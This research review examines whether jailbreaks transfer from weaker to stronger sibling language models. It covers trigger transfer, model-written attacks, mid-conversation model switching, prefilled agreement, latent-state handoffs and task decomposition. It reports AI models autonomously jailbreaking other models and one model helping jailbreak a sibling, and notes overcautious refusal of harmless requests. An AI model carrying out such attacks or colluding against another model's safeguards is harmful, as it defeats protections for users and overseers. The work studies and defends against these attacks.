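*Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2025) found much less transfer, even between siblings. It studied adversarial triggers, which are strings of text, usually nonsense, that an automated search finds and adds to a harmful request. The search uses the model's internal calculations, so it requires an open model. In 2023, Zou and colleagues reported that triggers found on small open models also worked on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and many researchers came to believe that triggers transfer widely.

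Meade and colleagues tested that belief on 13 open models. They searched for three triggers on each source model, or set of source models, spending up to 24 hours on each trigger. They used the same 25 harmful requests throughout. They measured how many percentage points each trigger added to the attack success rate, so that a model that would have complied anyway could not make a trigger look effective.

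Triggers found on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model did not work reliably on its 13-billion-parameter sibling, or vice versa. Both were among the six models in the study trained with preference optimisation, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse answers. None of the six was consistently vulnerable to triggers found on other models.

Many of the Llama 2 triggers barely worked on the model that produced them, so this result does not necessarily contradict the finding that similar models share jailbreaks. The three triggers found on the 13-billion-parameter model added an average of 4.0 points on that model. Two failed on all 25 requests, and the third worked on about three. By Angell and colleagues' definition, the two that failed had no strength on the source model, so there was no working jailbreak to transfer.

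Transfer from the smaller Llama to the larger one is more relevant here, and it also failed. This is less surprising given that a day's search on the larger model itself produced so little. To succeed, a trigger found on the smaller model would have had to work better than most of those made for the larger one.

The two studies also count such cases differently. In their distillation results, Angell and colleagues included only jailbreaks that reached a set strength on the source, which would have excluded most of these triggers. Meade and colleagues counted them as failures. The first method is suited to measuring what happens once a user has a good jailbreak, and the second to measuring how often the whole attempt, including the search, succeeds.

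### Attack type, training and measurement

The type of attack probably explains part of the remaining disagreement. According to Angell, nonsense text added to the end of a request transferred less well in his team's data than persona-style jailbreaks did, and less well than the original reports had claimed. Meade and colleagues worked mainly with that kind of text. They also tried a method that produces fluent English, but it transferred just as poorly to the preference-optimised models. Those fluent jailbreaks were found on two Vicuna models, which had much weaker safety training, so the test is weak evidence about transfer between siblings that both have strong safety training.

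Training made a large difference to how easily a model could be jailbroken. Some of the models in Meade and colleagues' study had learned to refuse only by imitating examples of good answers. They refused most harmful requests without a trigger, but 100 steps of the search were enough to find triggers that raised the success rate by at least 40 percentage points on most of them. The same number of steps produced no increase on the smaller Llama 2. Triggers found on other models also worked on several of the models trained by imitation.

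Preference optimisation can't be the whole explanation, though. Meade and colleagues trained a small Llama model by each method on the same data, and the two versions were about equally vulnerable. They suspect the model was too small, or the data too limited, for preference optimisation to help. Angell and colleagues also tested some preference-optimised models, since both studies included the original Gemma models with 2 and 7 billion parameters.

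The Llama 2 models were unusually hard to jailbreak. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) found that three of them, along with the first 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, resisted attacks far better than their general ability would suggest. They note that Llama 2 was known for refusing even harmless requests. Later Llama models lost this extra resistance. Angell and colleagues tested Llama 3 and its successors but not Llama 2, so their sample left out the pair that gives the strongest evidence against transfer between siblings, though that pair was atypical.

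Differences in measurement widen the gap between the results. Meade and colleagues generated one answer to each request, always choosing the model's most likely next token (a word or part of a word), and stopped after 64 tokens. Angell and colleagues took the best of ten varied answers. A jailbreak with a 5% chance of working on each attempt will succeed at least once in ten attempts about 40% of the time, while a single attempt will usually fail.

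Meade and colleagues also used a looser judge, a model that labels an answer harmful or harmless without checking whether it helps with the request. Angell and colleagues chose a judge that also looks for useful content. The looser judge should have made transfer look more common, so it can't explain why Meade and colleagues found less transfer.

Meade and colleagues checked whether they had failed to repeat the earlier work. Using a setup close to that of Zou and colleagues, they got similar success rates on the models that both studies covered, and again had no success on Llama 2. They concluded that their wider choice of models explained most of the difference. They say that triggers which transfer to well-guarded models may exist, and claim only that the search doesn't find them reliably.

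The two studies conflict less than their main results suggest. Strong persona-style jailbreaks can transfer between similar models, while weak nonsense triggers rarely transfer to a very resistant one. Nobody has tested the same jailbreaks on the same siblings with both sets of measurements to separate the causes. The two Gemma models used in both studies would be an obvious place to start.

### Can the weaker model do the searching?

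So far, a person or a separate program has searched for jailbreaks by attacking the weaker sibling. The weaker sibling could also write jailbreaks itself and try them directly on the stronger one. The internal similarity of the two models then matters less than whether the weaker one is capable enough to persuade the stronger one.

Panfilov and colleagues studied this with more than 600 attacker-target pairs. Their 22 attackers were open models, and the 29 targets included closed ones such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They first removed the attackers' safety training so that refusals to write jailbreaks would not affect the results. Each attacker wrote jailbreaks for 50 harmful requests using four automated methods, and a request counted as a success if any of up to 25 attempts worked.

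More capable models were better attackers, and their average success rose almost linearly with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. The link was strongest for the test's social science questions, including psychology, which may mean that understanding people helps a model write persuasive prompts. More capable targets were generally harder to jailbreak. The capability gap between the two models mattered most, and success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker.

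To calculate the gap, Panfilov and colleagues converted each model's test score to log-odds, the natural logarithm of the share of questions it got right divided by the share it got wrong. They then subtracted the target's figure from the attacker's. For a typical target, they found roughly this relationship:

log-odds of a successful jailbreak = 1.73 × capability gap − 0.79

The formula gives these predictions for some invented scores:

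| Attacker's test score | Target's test score | Capability gap | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| **70%** | 50% | +0.85 | 66% |
| **50%** | 50% | 0 | 31% |
| **50%** | 70% | −0.85 | 9% |
| **50%** | 80% | −1.39 | 4% |

This gap is always negative when a weaker model attacks a stronger sibling. An attacker that scores 50% would succeed on about a third of requests against a target with the same score, but on fewer than a tenth against a sibling that scores 70%. These are estimates for a typical target, and individual models varied a good deal. At very wide gaps, beyond −3.5, Panfilov and colleagues report that success did not exceed 20%. The formula predicts almost no success there, so it may underestimate how often a very weak attacker can succeed.

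Success also depends on the attack method. Tree search worked best when the capability gap between attacker and target was wide. Weak attackers were poor at judging which of their prompts were promising, but this mattered little. When Panfilov and colleagues gave the same attackers better judges, it helped them pick the best prompt first but barely changed how many requests they could get the target to comply with in 25 attempts.

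A general knowledge test is also an imperfect measure of skill at jailbreaking. A weak model trained specifically for jailbreaking could do better than its test score suggests, although Panfilov and colleagues note that such attackers have often transferred poorly to newer targets. A person working with a weak model could also do better than predicted, because people reuse successful tricks on later requests, while these automated methods mostly start over each time.

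The gap between two commercial siblings may be narrower than their prices suggest. If both do very well on a general test, the formula predicts a fair chance of success even when one is far better at a dangerous skill such as writing exploits. There is no gap when a model attacks a copy of itself. *Jailbreaking to Jailbreak* (2025), from Scale AI, reports that such attacks work and that models became much more vulnerable to them over the preceding 12 months.

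*Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* (2026) reports an even higher overall success rate, 97.14%, for reasoning models that planned and carried out jailbreaks without supervision. This doesn't contradict the finding that weak attackers struggle against strong targets, because these attackers were capable models and the figure covers all combinations of attacker and target.

A commercial sibling has its own safeguards, which a user would have to get past before it would help search for jailbreaks. Scale AI found that a model's willingness to help could change between releases. The June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly resisted requests to jailbreak other models, while the October version was willing and usually needed about six turns of conversation to get its best results. GPT-4o would not attempt jailbreaks with similar prompting. A provider could therefore test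 whether a cheaper sibling refuses to attack other models before releasing it.

### What is missing for closed siblings

Few of these results involve a weaker and a stronger closed model from the same provider, but *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts* (2025) reports one. It used an automated search to develop persona prompts on GPT-4o-mini, then tested them unchanged on its larger sibling, GPT-4o. On one set of harmful requests, adding the persona prompts reduced refusals by 70% on GPT-4o and by 50% on Qwen2.5-14B, a model from another company.

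This is direct evidence that a cheaper closed model can be used to search for jailbreaks that work on other models, and the larger fall in refusals on the sibling fits the idea that siblings are more alike. But two targets are too few to separate the effect of sharing a provider from ordinary differences in how easy models are to jailbreak. The figures also count refusals, and an answer that isn't a refusal may still be useless. Angell and colleagues ran into this problem and found that weaker judges, which often count any non-refusal as a success, greatly overestimate transfer. Both GPT models also date from 2024, so the result may not hold for current ones.

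Franco's attacks on the Claude models Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 found very different weak points, but the separate success rates for each model can't show whether a jailbreak that worked on one would also have worked on another. Outsiders also can't measure how similar the models are internally.

Jailbreaks may still transfer more easily between siblings than between unrelated models. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview with Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, describes how attacks optimised on open models have become less likely to work on commercial ones as companies' training methods have grown apart. Two models from the same company may share much more of their training. But a jailbreak that gets past the refusal training of both siblings can still fail if the stronger one has a stricter classifier in front of it.

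A closed sibling also lacks two of the advantages that Angell gives for searching on an open model, which are that attackers can use the model's internal calculations and that nobody can ban them for trying. The provider that guards the stronger model sees the failed attempts on the weaker one. The weaker sibling may still be cheaper to query and less likely to refuse.

A proper test would take jailbreaks that work repeatedly on the weaker sibling and try each one many times on the stronger sibling, with fallback switched off. It would also try them on an equally well-guarded model from another company. Otherwise, a jailbreak that works on almost any model would look like evidence of a weakness that siblings share.

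## What changes when a conversation moves from a weaker model to a stronger one?

In a handoff, the stronger model receives the weaker model's answers, which it doesn't when a user tries a transferred jailbreak. For example, a newspaper reader could ask the stronger model to correct a crossword grid that the weaker model got half wrong, even though the stronger model might have refused to solve the crossword in a fresh conversation.

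### Why earlier compliance matters

In a chat, a language model replies by continuing the text of the conversation so far, with each message labeled as the user's or the assistant's. The labels don't normally show which model wrote an assistant message, so the stronger model may treat the weaker model's agreement to help as its own. A refusal would then contradict that agreement.

Training makes models consistent, which is usually useful, but Kien Do, a developer at the security company TrendAI, explains that this consistency can work against refusals. Refusal training mostly affects the first few words of a reply, so a model that starts by agreeing tends to continue. Agreement in an earlier message probably has a weaker effect, because the new reply can still begin with a refusal.

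Khraishi and colleagues measured how much it matters who wrote the earlier messages, using harmless tasks. One model handled the early turns of a conversation and another the last. They defined the effect of switching from model A to model B as:

effect = B's score after A's turns − B's score after its own turns

For questions about a short passage, switching between GPT-5 models had an effect close to zero. In a second task, where each turn added instructions about format or wording, moving up from GPT-5-nano to GPT-5.2 lowered the success rate by 2.5 percentage points, and moving from Claude Haiku 4.5 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 lowered it by 2, but chance could explain either drop. Moving down from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5-nano raised the success rate by about 11 percentage points.

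Khraishi and colleagues suggest that models from the same provider work well together because they share conventions. However, an effect near zero doesn't mean that the other model's answers had no influence. The comparison is with a conversation in which the model wrote the earlier turns itself, so a model that treated the other model's answers exactly like its own would also score near zero. That would be a problem with a harmful request, because the stronger model would treat the weaker model's answer as its own when it would have refused the request itself.

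In *Response Attack*, Miao, Li and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test with harmful requests. They had an open model without safeguards write a harmful answer, placed it in the conversation as if the target model had written it, and sent a follow-up request. The inserted answer was either complete, with a follow-up asking for something beyond it, or an outline, with a follow-up asking for the missing details.

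Across eight target models, the average attack success rate was 94.8% with complete answers and 89.1% with outlines. The best of nine earlier jailbreak methods reached 82.8%. A request counted as a success if a judge model gave any of up to three such conversations the highest harmfulness score.

The outline version is closer to what a user could do with a weaker model from the same provider, which may be able to explain roughly how something works but not the details. In the complete-answer version, the user already has much of what they want, and the judge scored how harmful the new reply was, not how much it added to that answer.

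These rates don't isolate the effect of the inserted answer, because the method also reworded each request to look more legitimate, but Miao and colleagues conclude from further tests that the inserted answer was decisive. They didn't set out to study models from the same provider. Judging by its name, the model that wrote the answers was a modified QwQ, which would make QwQ-32B its only close relative among the targets. QwQ-32B gave harmful answers to 96% of the requests, but it did almost as badly against one of the earlier methods, so the result is little evidence that the relationship between the models mattered. The targets included no Claude models and nothing newer than early 2025.

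*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* suggests that a single model's own unsafe answers may also make it less safe later in a conversation. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), a test of conversations that include images, found that models often answered harmless early questions correctly and then failed to adjust when the user's purpose became dangerous. In its worked examples, only Claude Opus 4.5 consistently refused at that point and explained why.

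### Is a chat service only as secure as its weakest model?

Most chat services let users pick a model from a menu. If a user can get a harmful answer from any model on the menu and then continue the conversation with the strongest one, the strongest model's own refusals may not matter much. One argument is therefore that a service is only as secure as the weakest model it offers.

Taken literally, the argument assumes that the stronger model always continues what the weaker one began. Suppose the newspaper's small model gives in to 90% of attempts, and the large model continues from the small one's grid in 10%. A single attempt at the whole sequence then works 9% of the time. But the reader needs the small model's grid only once and can keep asking the large model to improve it. If those attempts are independent, ten of them give a 65% chance of at least one success. The service is therefore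 less secure than its strongest model is alone, but how much less depends on how often that model continues from the weaker one's output.

Almost nobody has measured whether a stronger commercial model goes further after a weaker one from the same provider complies, and the evidence that this happens is mostly anecdotal. The results from Miao and colleagues make it plausible, but the harmful answer in their tests came from a model with no safeguards. A weaker commercial model might refuse, or answer so cautiously that the stronger one has little to build on.

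In 2025, models that reasoned before answering were still vulnerable, even though reasoning might be expected to help them notice that the earlier compliance was a mistake. Miao and colleagues tested two open reasoning models, QwQ-32B and a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers, and their method succeeded on at least 92% of requests to each. More capable models do sometimes resist the attack.

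Newer models may do better. Do cites research by Africa and colleagues in which some recent models, particularly Claude Opus 4.5, could detect that someone had inserted text into their earlier replies. It is less clear whether they would notice a genuine answer from a sibling model, since it may closely resemble their own writing. Even if they noticed, they would still have to refuse. Anthropic's newest models at least have a chance to notice and refuse, because users of its chat service can't turn off their reasoning.

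Providers could also train models on conversations in which earlier turns came from other models or included bad answers, and the correct next step is to refuse. This seems promising because the weakness may come simply from a lack of such examples in training. It would also help in long conversations with a single model. But safety training has often left gaps that users later found, and no published test shows how well this kind of training would work on commercial models from the same provider.

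### Which services let users switch

Around the end of 2025, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok reportedly let users change models mid-conversation, but Claude's chat service did not. According to an older Anthropic help page, *How can I change the model version that I’m chatting with?*, choosing a different model in an existing chat started a new chat. The stronger model therefore didn't see the weaker one's answers unless the user copied them into a message. Copied answers would appear as the user's words, so the stronger model would have less reason to treat them as its own.

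That restriction no longer applies. Anthropic's *Change the model, effort, and thinking settings* now says users can change the model at any point in a conversation, starting with the next response. Anthropic's *Release notes* don't announce or explain the change. Anthropic may have judged that its newer models can handle a conversation started with another model, or that its classifiers would catch the harmful results, or it may have wanted a more convenient product. Its service also automatically switches some conversations in the opposite direction, from a Fable model to a less capable Opus model.

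Google made it easier to switch models in a redesign of Gemini. Li reported in *Gemini redesign moves model switcher into the prompt bar* that users could now choose a different model for the next message in the same conversation. The model menu is still in the message box, according to Google's *Use Gemini Apps*. Paying users who reach their limit can continue a chat with Flash-Lite, the lightest model.

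ChatGPT's model menu is also inside the conversation, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu* guide, and OpenAI's instructions include nothing about a model change opening a new chat. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* lists GPT-6.2, GPT-6 Pro and the older GPT-5.6 Sol among the choices. When a user reaches a limit, ChatGPT may continue with another model.

Providers have made their menus less exposed to these jailbreaks in one respect, by removing some older models. Engadget reported in *You can pick ChatGPT's older AI models again* that OpenAI put GPT-4o back in the menu for paying users after launching GPT-5 in 2025. For some months, those users could choose between a 2024 model and OpenAI's newest. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, and Anthropic removed Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 from its menu in January.

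OpenAI has also reduced the number of switches within a conversation. In August 2026, iGeeksBlog's *ChatGPT gets a GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning slider as Luna expands free chats* reported that the fastest setting used GPT-5.5 and the next one up used GPT-5.6 Sol, so moving up from the fastest setting changed the model. Now, for paying users who choose GPT-6, GPT-6 Sol covers every setting from the fastest to the second highest, and only the Pro setting uses the stronger GPT-6 Astra.

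Retiring a model doesn't remove what it wrote. OpenAI's *What to expect when models change* says that users' earlier conversations can carry over to newer models. In that case, the provider makes the switch from the older model to the newer one. A user who obtained a harmful answer from a model before its retirement might be able to reopen the chat and ask the newer model to continue.

A provider's rules for its own app also don't apply to other companies' products. In *If I change a model*, a discussion on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, users explain that they can switch between models from different companies mid-chat and keep the conversation.

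### When the user writes the model's words

Developers who use a model through its API send the whole conversation with every request, so they can write the assistant's earlier messages themselves. They can fabricate the assistant's agreement instead of getting it from a weaker model. The weakest-model argument matters most for chat apps, where ordinary users can't edit the assistant's messages and must get a real model to produce them.

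Some APIs also let developers write the beginning of the model's reply, a feature called prefill. Developers used it for harmless purposes such as making the model answer in a fixed format, but it also let them insert agreement at the start of the reply, where refusal training matters most. When a developer asked OpenAI for the feature, one of the company's engineers declined because "it gets around some of our policy/safety training".

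Do's tests of the technique used requests for malicious code and for the hidden instructions that a company gives its model. Seven of the ten models with published results accepted a prefilled opening, and all seven sometimes complied, at rates from 0.5% for GPT-4o-mini to 15.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The rate for Claude Sonnet 4 was 8.3%. For the other three models, including Claude Opus 4.6, the service rejected the request before it reached the model.

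Most successful attempts also inserted an earlier message in which the assistant agreed to help. This fits the idea that past compliance adds to the pressure to comply. But Do gives no success rates for the same requests without inserted text, so the size of the effect is unknown. Some of the code in the published examples was also trivial.

OpenAI's API and Amazon's Bedrock service reject prefilled openings, and Anthropic stopped accepting them with its Claude 4.6 models. In Do's tests, Google's service accepted them for Gemini but not for Claude Opus 4.6, and Microsoft's Azure accepted them for GPT-4o. The common programs for running open models don't block prefilled openings by default.

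The block on prefill only checks that the last message comes from the user. It doesn't stop anyone from inventing earlier assistant messages, and the conversations that Miao and colleagues built would pass it because each ended with a request from the user. Banning prefill therefore prevents the most direct version of the problem but not the version that resembles a handoff. To prevent that too, a provider would have to check whether its own models had written the earlier messages, and even that check would accept a genuine answer from one of its weaker models.

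### When software makes the switch

Many systems switch models without asking the user. A router reads each request and picks a model to answer it. According to OpenAI's August 2025 guide to ChatGPT, GPT-5 chose between a quick mode and a slower reasoning mode based partly on the conversation. A cascade starts with a cheap model and passes a request to a stronger one if the cheap model can't handle it. A subagent is a model, often a cheaper one, that does part of a task for the main model and returns the result.

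A cascade moves conversations from a weaker model to a stronger one, which is the direction the weakest-model argument warns about. If the weaker model agrees to a harmful request but can't complete it, the system may treat the request as an ordinary hard problem and send it to the stronger model. Routers can also make this switch between messages, and researchers have shown that the wording of a request can force a router to choose a particular model. A user may therefore be able to cause a switch even in a service that has no menu for choosing models.

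Subagents usually report back to the main model in text. The main model is less likely to treat this report as its own earlier output, provided the system labels it as coming from another source.

Khraishi and colleagues recommend that companies record which model wrote each turn, monitor the first reply after every switch, and replay old conversations through a new model before introducing it. Their concern was quality, but the same replay could include conversations in which the weaker model had given a harmful answer. A company would have to test refusals directly, because in their results, how well a model handled another model's conversation on one of the two tasks only weakly predicted how well it did on the other (the correlation was about 0.2).

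### Passing internal state instead of text

In all of these cases, the stronger model reads the text of the conversation. *Latent-in-the-Middle* (Baser, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested systems in which it doesn't. A program called a mapper takes the intermediate results that the first model stored while reading and converts them into the form that the second model would have produced. The second model then reads only the last token of the prompt and begins its answer.

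This is still mainly a research technique, although one company has begun to offer it as a service. There is no public sign that Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini use it when a user switches models, so the results don't show what happens when someone does that in a chat app.

Baser and colleagues used three pairs of open sibling models: Qwen3 (14 and 32 billion parameters), Llama 3 (3 and 8 billion) and Ministral 3 (8 and 14 billion). For each pair they tried four kinds of mapper, including CacheBridge, and built each mapper once from web pages and once from chat conversations. In each of the 24 resulting settings, they sent 240 harmful requests and compared the answers with those of a model that had processed the requests itself.

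A single handoff from the smaller model to the larger one, without any jailbreak attempt, significantly raised the rate of harmful answers in 13 of the 24 settings, by up to 24.6 percentage points. In 7 of those 13, the rate was also significantly higher than the smaller model's. The smaller model's weaker refusals can't fully explain those 7 results, so the conversion itself must have damaged something that refusal depends on. In four Llama settings the handoff made the model safer, though two of those improvements disappeared when the researchers varied how the model chose its words.

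They then passed the same stored results back and forth between the two siblings up to six times before letting either one answer. Repeated switching raised the attack success rate in 16 of the 24 settings:

| Family | Mappers built from web pages | Mappers built from chats | Largest increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3** | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 20.8 |
| **Llama 3** | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 29.2 |
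| **Ministral 3** | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 38.8 |

Of the eight settings with no increase, four used Qwen models and four used Llama models. Switching only lowered the rate in six of them and made no significant difference in the other two. Baser and colleagues suggest that in some of these settings the models lost their abilities before they stopped refusing. They also write that web-page mappers gave no increase for either family, but their detailed results include the 29.2-point increase for Llama shown in the table.

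That loss of ability also makes the increases less alarming. After three or more handoffs, scores on school-level maths problems fell significantly in all 24 settings, and after six, the models in 16 settings solved at most a tenth of them. The largest increase in harmful answers usually came after two or three handoffs, so a user would not need six. Even so, someone who turned to the stronger model for its ability might get a compliant but wrong answer. The judge checked whether answers were harmful and didn't measure how much ability remained.

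No model wrote anything between the switches, so the larger model never received a harmful answer from another model. The effect came from converting the stored results, and it would have arisen even if both models had firmly refused such requests in text. In a real conversation, both the conversion and the other model's text would influence the larger model. Baser and colleagues note that text written between switches might partly restore the larger model's own representation of the request, or might make the problem worse.

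Another of their tests is closer to the case of a poorly guarded model from the same provider. They replaced the smaller model with a public copy whose refusals someone had removed, and did not change the larger model or the mapper. Harmful answers increased in all 24 settings, by 16 to 45 points. One such copy of the smaller Qwen model answered 187 requests that the larger model refused when it read them itself. After a handoff, the larger model answered 123 of them. A tendency to comply can therefore pass from one model to another without any text, at least when the smaller model has no refusals left.

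The direction of the switch mattered less than one might expect. Switching from the larger model to the smaller one also increased harmful answers in 15 of the 24 settings. In both directions, one model answered a request that another had read.

The same problem affects subagents. Baser and colleagues tested a model that Meta had trained to ignore instructions planted in web pages and documents. It followed 0.4% of them when it read the material itself, but up to 44.2% when a subagent read the material and passed on converted results. Even with no mapper to convert the results, it followed 31.9% when they came from the untrained version of the same model. The protection came mostly from how the trained model read the material, so it helped little when another model did the reading.

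### A guard for converted results

Baser and colleagues propose a defence called HandoffGuard, which makes a small correction to the converted results before the larger model uses them. They trained it to make the larger model answer as it would have if it had read the request itself, so harmless requests should still get normal answers. The correction adds only 4% to 8% of the time the larger model would take to read a long prompt, so the handoff still saves computing time.

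There are two versions, and the stricter one also trained on deliberately disturbed inputs. The table gives the share of harmful requests that the larger model answered when the smaller model had no refusals:

| Family | Larger model alone | Handoff without guard | Milder guard | Stricter guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ministral 3** | 25.0% | 57.1% | 26.2% | 9.2% |
| **Qwen3** | 18.8% | 60.4% | 23.3% | 16.2% |
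| **Llama 3** | 30.0% | 51.7% | 26.7% | 14.6% |

The milder guard brought the larger model back to roughly its normal level of safety and barely affected its abilities. The stricter guard made the model safer than normal but also caused it to refuse harmless requests. On Llama, it refused 87% of harmless requests that involved role-play. Baser and colleagues therefore recommend the milder guard as the default.

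Both guards were tested on the altered models they had trained against, so the results don't show how well they would handle unfamiliar ones. Changing the mapper could also weaken the guards. With CacheBridge, the stricter guard lowered the rate on Qwen only from 55.0% to 33.8% until the researchers retrained it for that mapper. On Llama, the guards made one type of jailbreak more successful than it was against the larger model alone.

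An attacker who knew the guard's parameters could defeat it. Baser and colleagues raised the success rate to between 73% and 88% by training the smaller model against the stricter guard. The retrained model made the larger one begin its reply with agreement, although measurements of the larger model's internal activity showed that it still represented the request as harmful. When they trained the smaller model without access to the guard, the guard remained effective in both model families where they tried this. An operator would therefore have to keep the guard's parameters secret and make sure nobody had tampered with the smaller model. Baser and colleagues did not test the guard against repeated switching, so whether it would prevent the increases in those 16 settings is unknown.

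## Can a weaker model assemble what a stronger model refuses to give whole?

In a decomposition jailbreak, the stronger model receives only harmless-looking pieces of the task, whereas after a handoff it can read the earlier conversation and detect that something is wrong. In the crossword example, the large model would get one question about a Spanish river and another about a kind of hat, with nothing to connect either to the prize crossword.

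The weaker model still has to work out which pieces it is missing and fit the stronger model's answers together. The method is therefore only useful for tasks that the weaker model can't do alone but can complete with help. Researchers have to find such tasks before they can measure how well the method works.

### The original experiment

Glukhov and colleagues argued in 2023 that a user could get a single guarded model to do a harmful task by splitting it into harmless steps. Jones and colleagues added a second, weaker model to do the parts that the guarded one would refuse. Their main test used 100 programming problems, each paired with three possible security flaws. An attempt succeeded if the program worked and contained the chosen flaw.

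In the best-known result, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together succeeded 43% of the time. To check that the gain came from combining two models and not just from dividing the work, Jones and colleagues also had each model do both halves alone. Llama 2 70B then succeeded 3.3% of the time, compared with 2.0% when it tried the whole task at once. Opus never succeeded with either method.

The gain varied greatly with the weaker model:

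| Weaker model | Alone, best result | With Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|
| **Llama 2 7B** | 0% | 10.0% |
| **Llama 2 13B** | 0% | 4.0% |
| **Llama 2 70B** | 3.3% | 42.7% |
| **Mistral 7B** | 24.3% | 49.7% |
| **Mixtral 8x7B** | 25.3% | 31.3% |

The two smaller Llama models gained little, probably because they damaged the good code that Opus gave them. Mixtral could already do a quarter of the tasks by itself and gained only 6 percentage points.

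Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the 43% is evidence that the method can work, not an estimate for current products. Jones and colleagues expected the risk to grow as both weak and strong models improved. However, a better weak model can also do more of the harmful tasks alone, leaving fewer that require the strong model.

### A stricter test with newer models

In September 2026, Russinovich and colleagues at Microsoft published a test designed to isolate what the stronger model adds. The weaker model could query the stronger one, try out the answer and then query it again, while Jones and colleagues had used a fixed sequence of steps.

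A task counted only if the strong model could solve it but refused when given an added instruction, and if the weaker model failed it alone. Each model had up to three attempts per task.

These conditions removed most of the tasks. On CyBench, a set of exercises from security competitions, GPT-5.5 solved 32 of 43 tasks. The best of the weaker models, Google's open-weight Gemma 4 31B, could solve 18 of those by itself, leaving 14 on which GPT-5.5 could make a difference. The team also used BountyBench, which is harder because the model must write an exploit for a real flaw in real software, and the exploit must stop working once the flaw is fixed.

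The table shows how many of the remaining tasks each weaker model solved with help:

| Weaker model | CyBench, GPT-5.5 helping | CyBench, Opus 4.8 helping | BountyBench, GPT-5.5 helping | BountyBench, Opus 4.8 helping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemma 4 31B** | 8 of 14 | 7 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 2 of 3 |
| **Qwen3.6 27B** | 6 of 16 | 4 of 11 | 0 of 9 | 1 of 4 |
| **Muse-Glimmer 30B** | 6 of 21 | 6 of 15 | 0 of 22 | 0 of 13 |
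| **Gemma 4 12B** | 2 of 21 | 4 of 15 | 2 of 15 | 1 of 8 |

Only Gemma 4 31B solved more than half of its CyBench tasks, and the samples are small. A result of 8 out of 14 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 29% to 82%, and 2 out of 3 means very little. The columns also aren't a fair comparison of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 as helpers, because the two models were tested on different sets of tasks. Where the sets overlapped, the choice of helper often made little difference. For example, Muse-Glimmer solved the same six CyBench tasks with either one.

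Some of the successes may also have been luck. The researchers chose tasks that the weaker model had failed three times, then gave it up to three more attempts with help. A model that fails a task three times will occasionally solve it on the fourth attempt without help, and the researchers don't report rerunning the unaided model to measure how often this happens. Luck can't have contributed much for Muse-Glimmer on BountyBench, where the model solved none of 35 tasks.

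The weaker model's skill at using help, including knowing what to ask, seems to explain much of the difference. Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.6 each solved 14 of the 43 BountyBench tasks alone, but Gemma gained more from consultation. On one task the researchers examined closely, Gemma succeeded after three questions. Muse-Glimmer asked Opus 4.8 between 18 and 27 questions in each of its three attempts and failed every time. It kept asking about files that Opus could not see but that it could open itself.

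The main limitation is that the strong models refused only because of an instruction the researchers had added. The providers' normal safeguards were still on when these models solved the tasks directly, so a real user could have asked GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.8 for the whole solution and had a fair chance of getting it.

The researchers repeated that instruction with every piece of the task, so the strong model was under stricter rules than usual when it helped. The experiment is good evidence that decomposition can defeat a policy that judges one request at a time, but weaker evidence about tasks that a commercial model's own safeguards would block.

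In biology, the providers' safeguards prevented the team from choosing tasks this way, so it scored written answers out of 100 instead. Gemma 4 31B averaged 62.3 alone and 83.1 with help from either GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3. It still reached 75.3 without a strong model when the surrounding software gave it instructions for dividing the work and information about how its answers would be scored. The strong models therefore added less than 8 of the total gain of about 21 points. Grok 4.3 also judged the answers, and a higher score doesn't establish that anyone could do more with the text.

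### When the two models are siblings

None of Microsoft's pairs combined models from the same provider, and the researchers used versions of the weaker models that no longer refused harmful requests. A closed weaker model from the stronger model's provider keeps its refusal training. It also has to be given the whole harmful task, so it is more likely than the stronger model to recognise what the user wants.

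Jones and colleagues also tested models from the same provider, with much less success. They tried every combination of Claude 3 Haiku, Sonnet and Opus on the security-flaw task, and none exceeded a 4% success rate. Haiku, the smallest, reached 4.0% with help from Opus and 3.0% when it did both halves itself.

On a second set of tasks, which asked for hacking scripts, Haiku scored 10.8% alone and 13.1% with help from Opus, a difference well within the margin of error. Mixtral, which almost never refused, rose from 10.8% to 21.5% with the same help. The sibling pairs probably did badly because even the weakest Claude model often refused. A provider's models would lack this protection if one were much more willing to comply, as in the claim that Opus 4.8 helped jailbreak Fable 5 in June 2026.

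A pair of OpenAI models did much better in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026). The open-weight gpt-oss-120b directed several copies of the stronger GPT-5.2, none of which knew the overall goal. On a difficult selection of CyBench tasks, gpt-oss-120b solved none alone and between 36.7% and 40.0% with the copies' help. As in Microsoft's study, the tasks were treated as forbidden only for the experiment. The result shows that a weaker model can direct a stronger one from the same company, but not that the pair could get past OpenAI's safeguards.

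A more capable model from the same provider also tends to give more useful partial answers. In *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) took 600 harmful goals and had one Qwen2.5 model without refusals plan the questions and combine the answers, changing only the model that answered. Within both the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, a panel of judge models often rated the combined result more useful for the harmful goal when a larger model had answered. The Qwen3 tests paired two generations of models from one company, but the study examined the effect of size and didn't test whether a shared provider mattered.

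The refusal figures suggest that partial refusals protect poorly, since they often leave enough for another model to work with. GPT-5.2 refused only 1.8% of the pieces outright and another 19.2% in part, but its answers still compared well with those of other models in usefulness to an attacker. DeepSeek's model refused 11.1% outright, and its answers were less useful.

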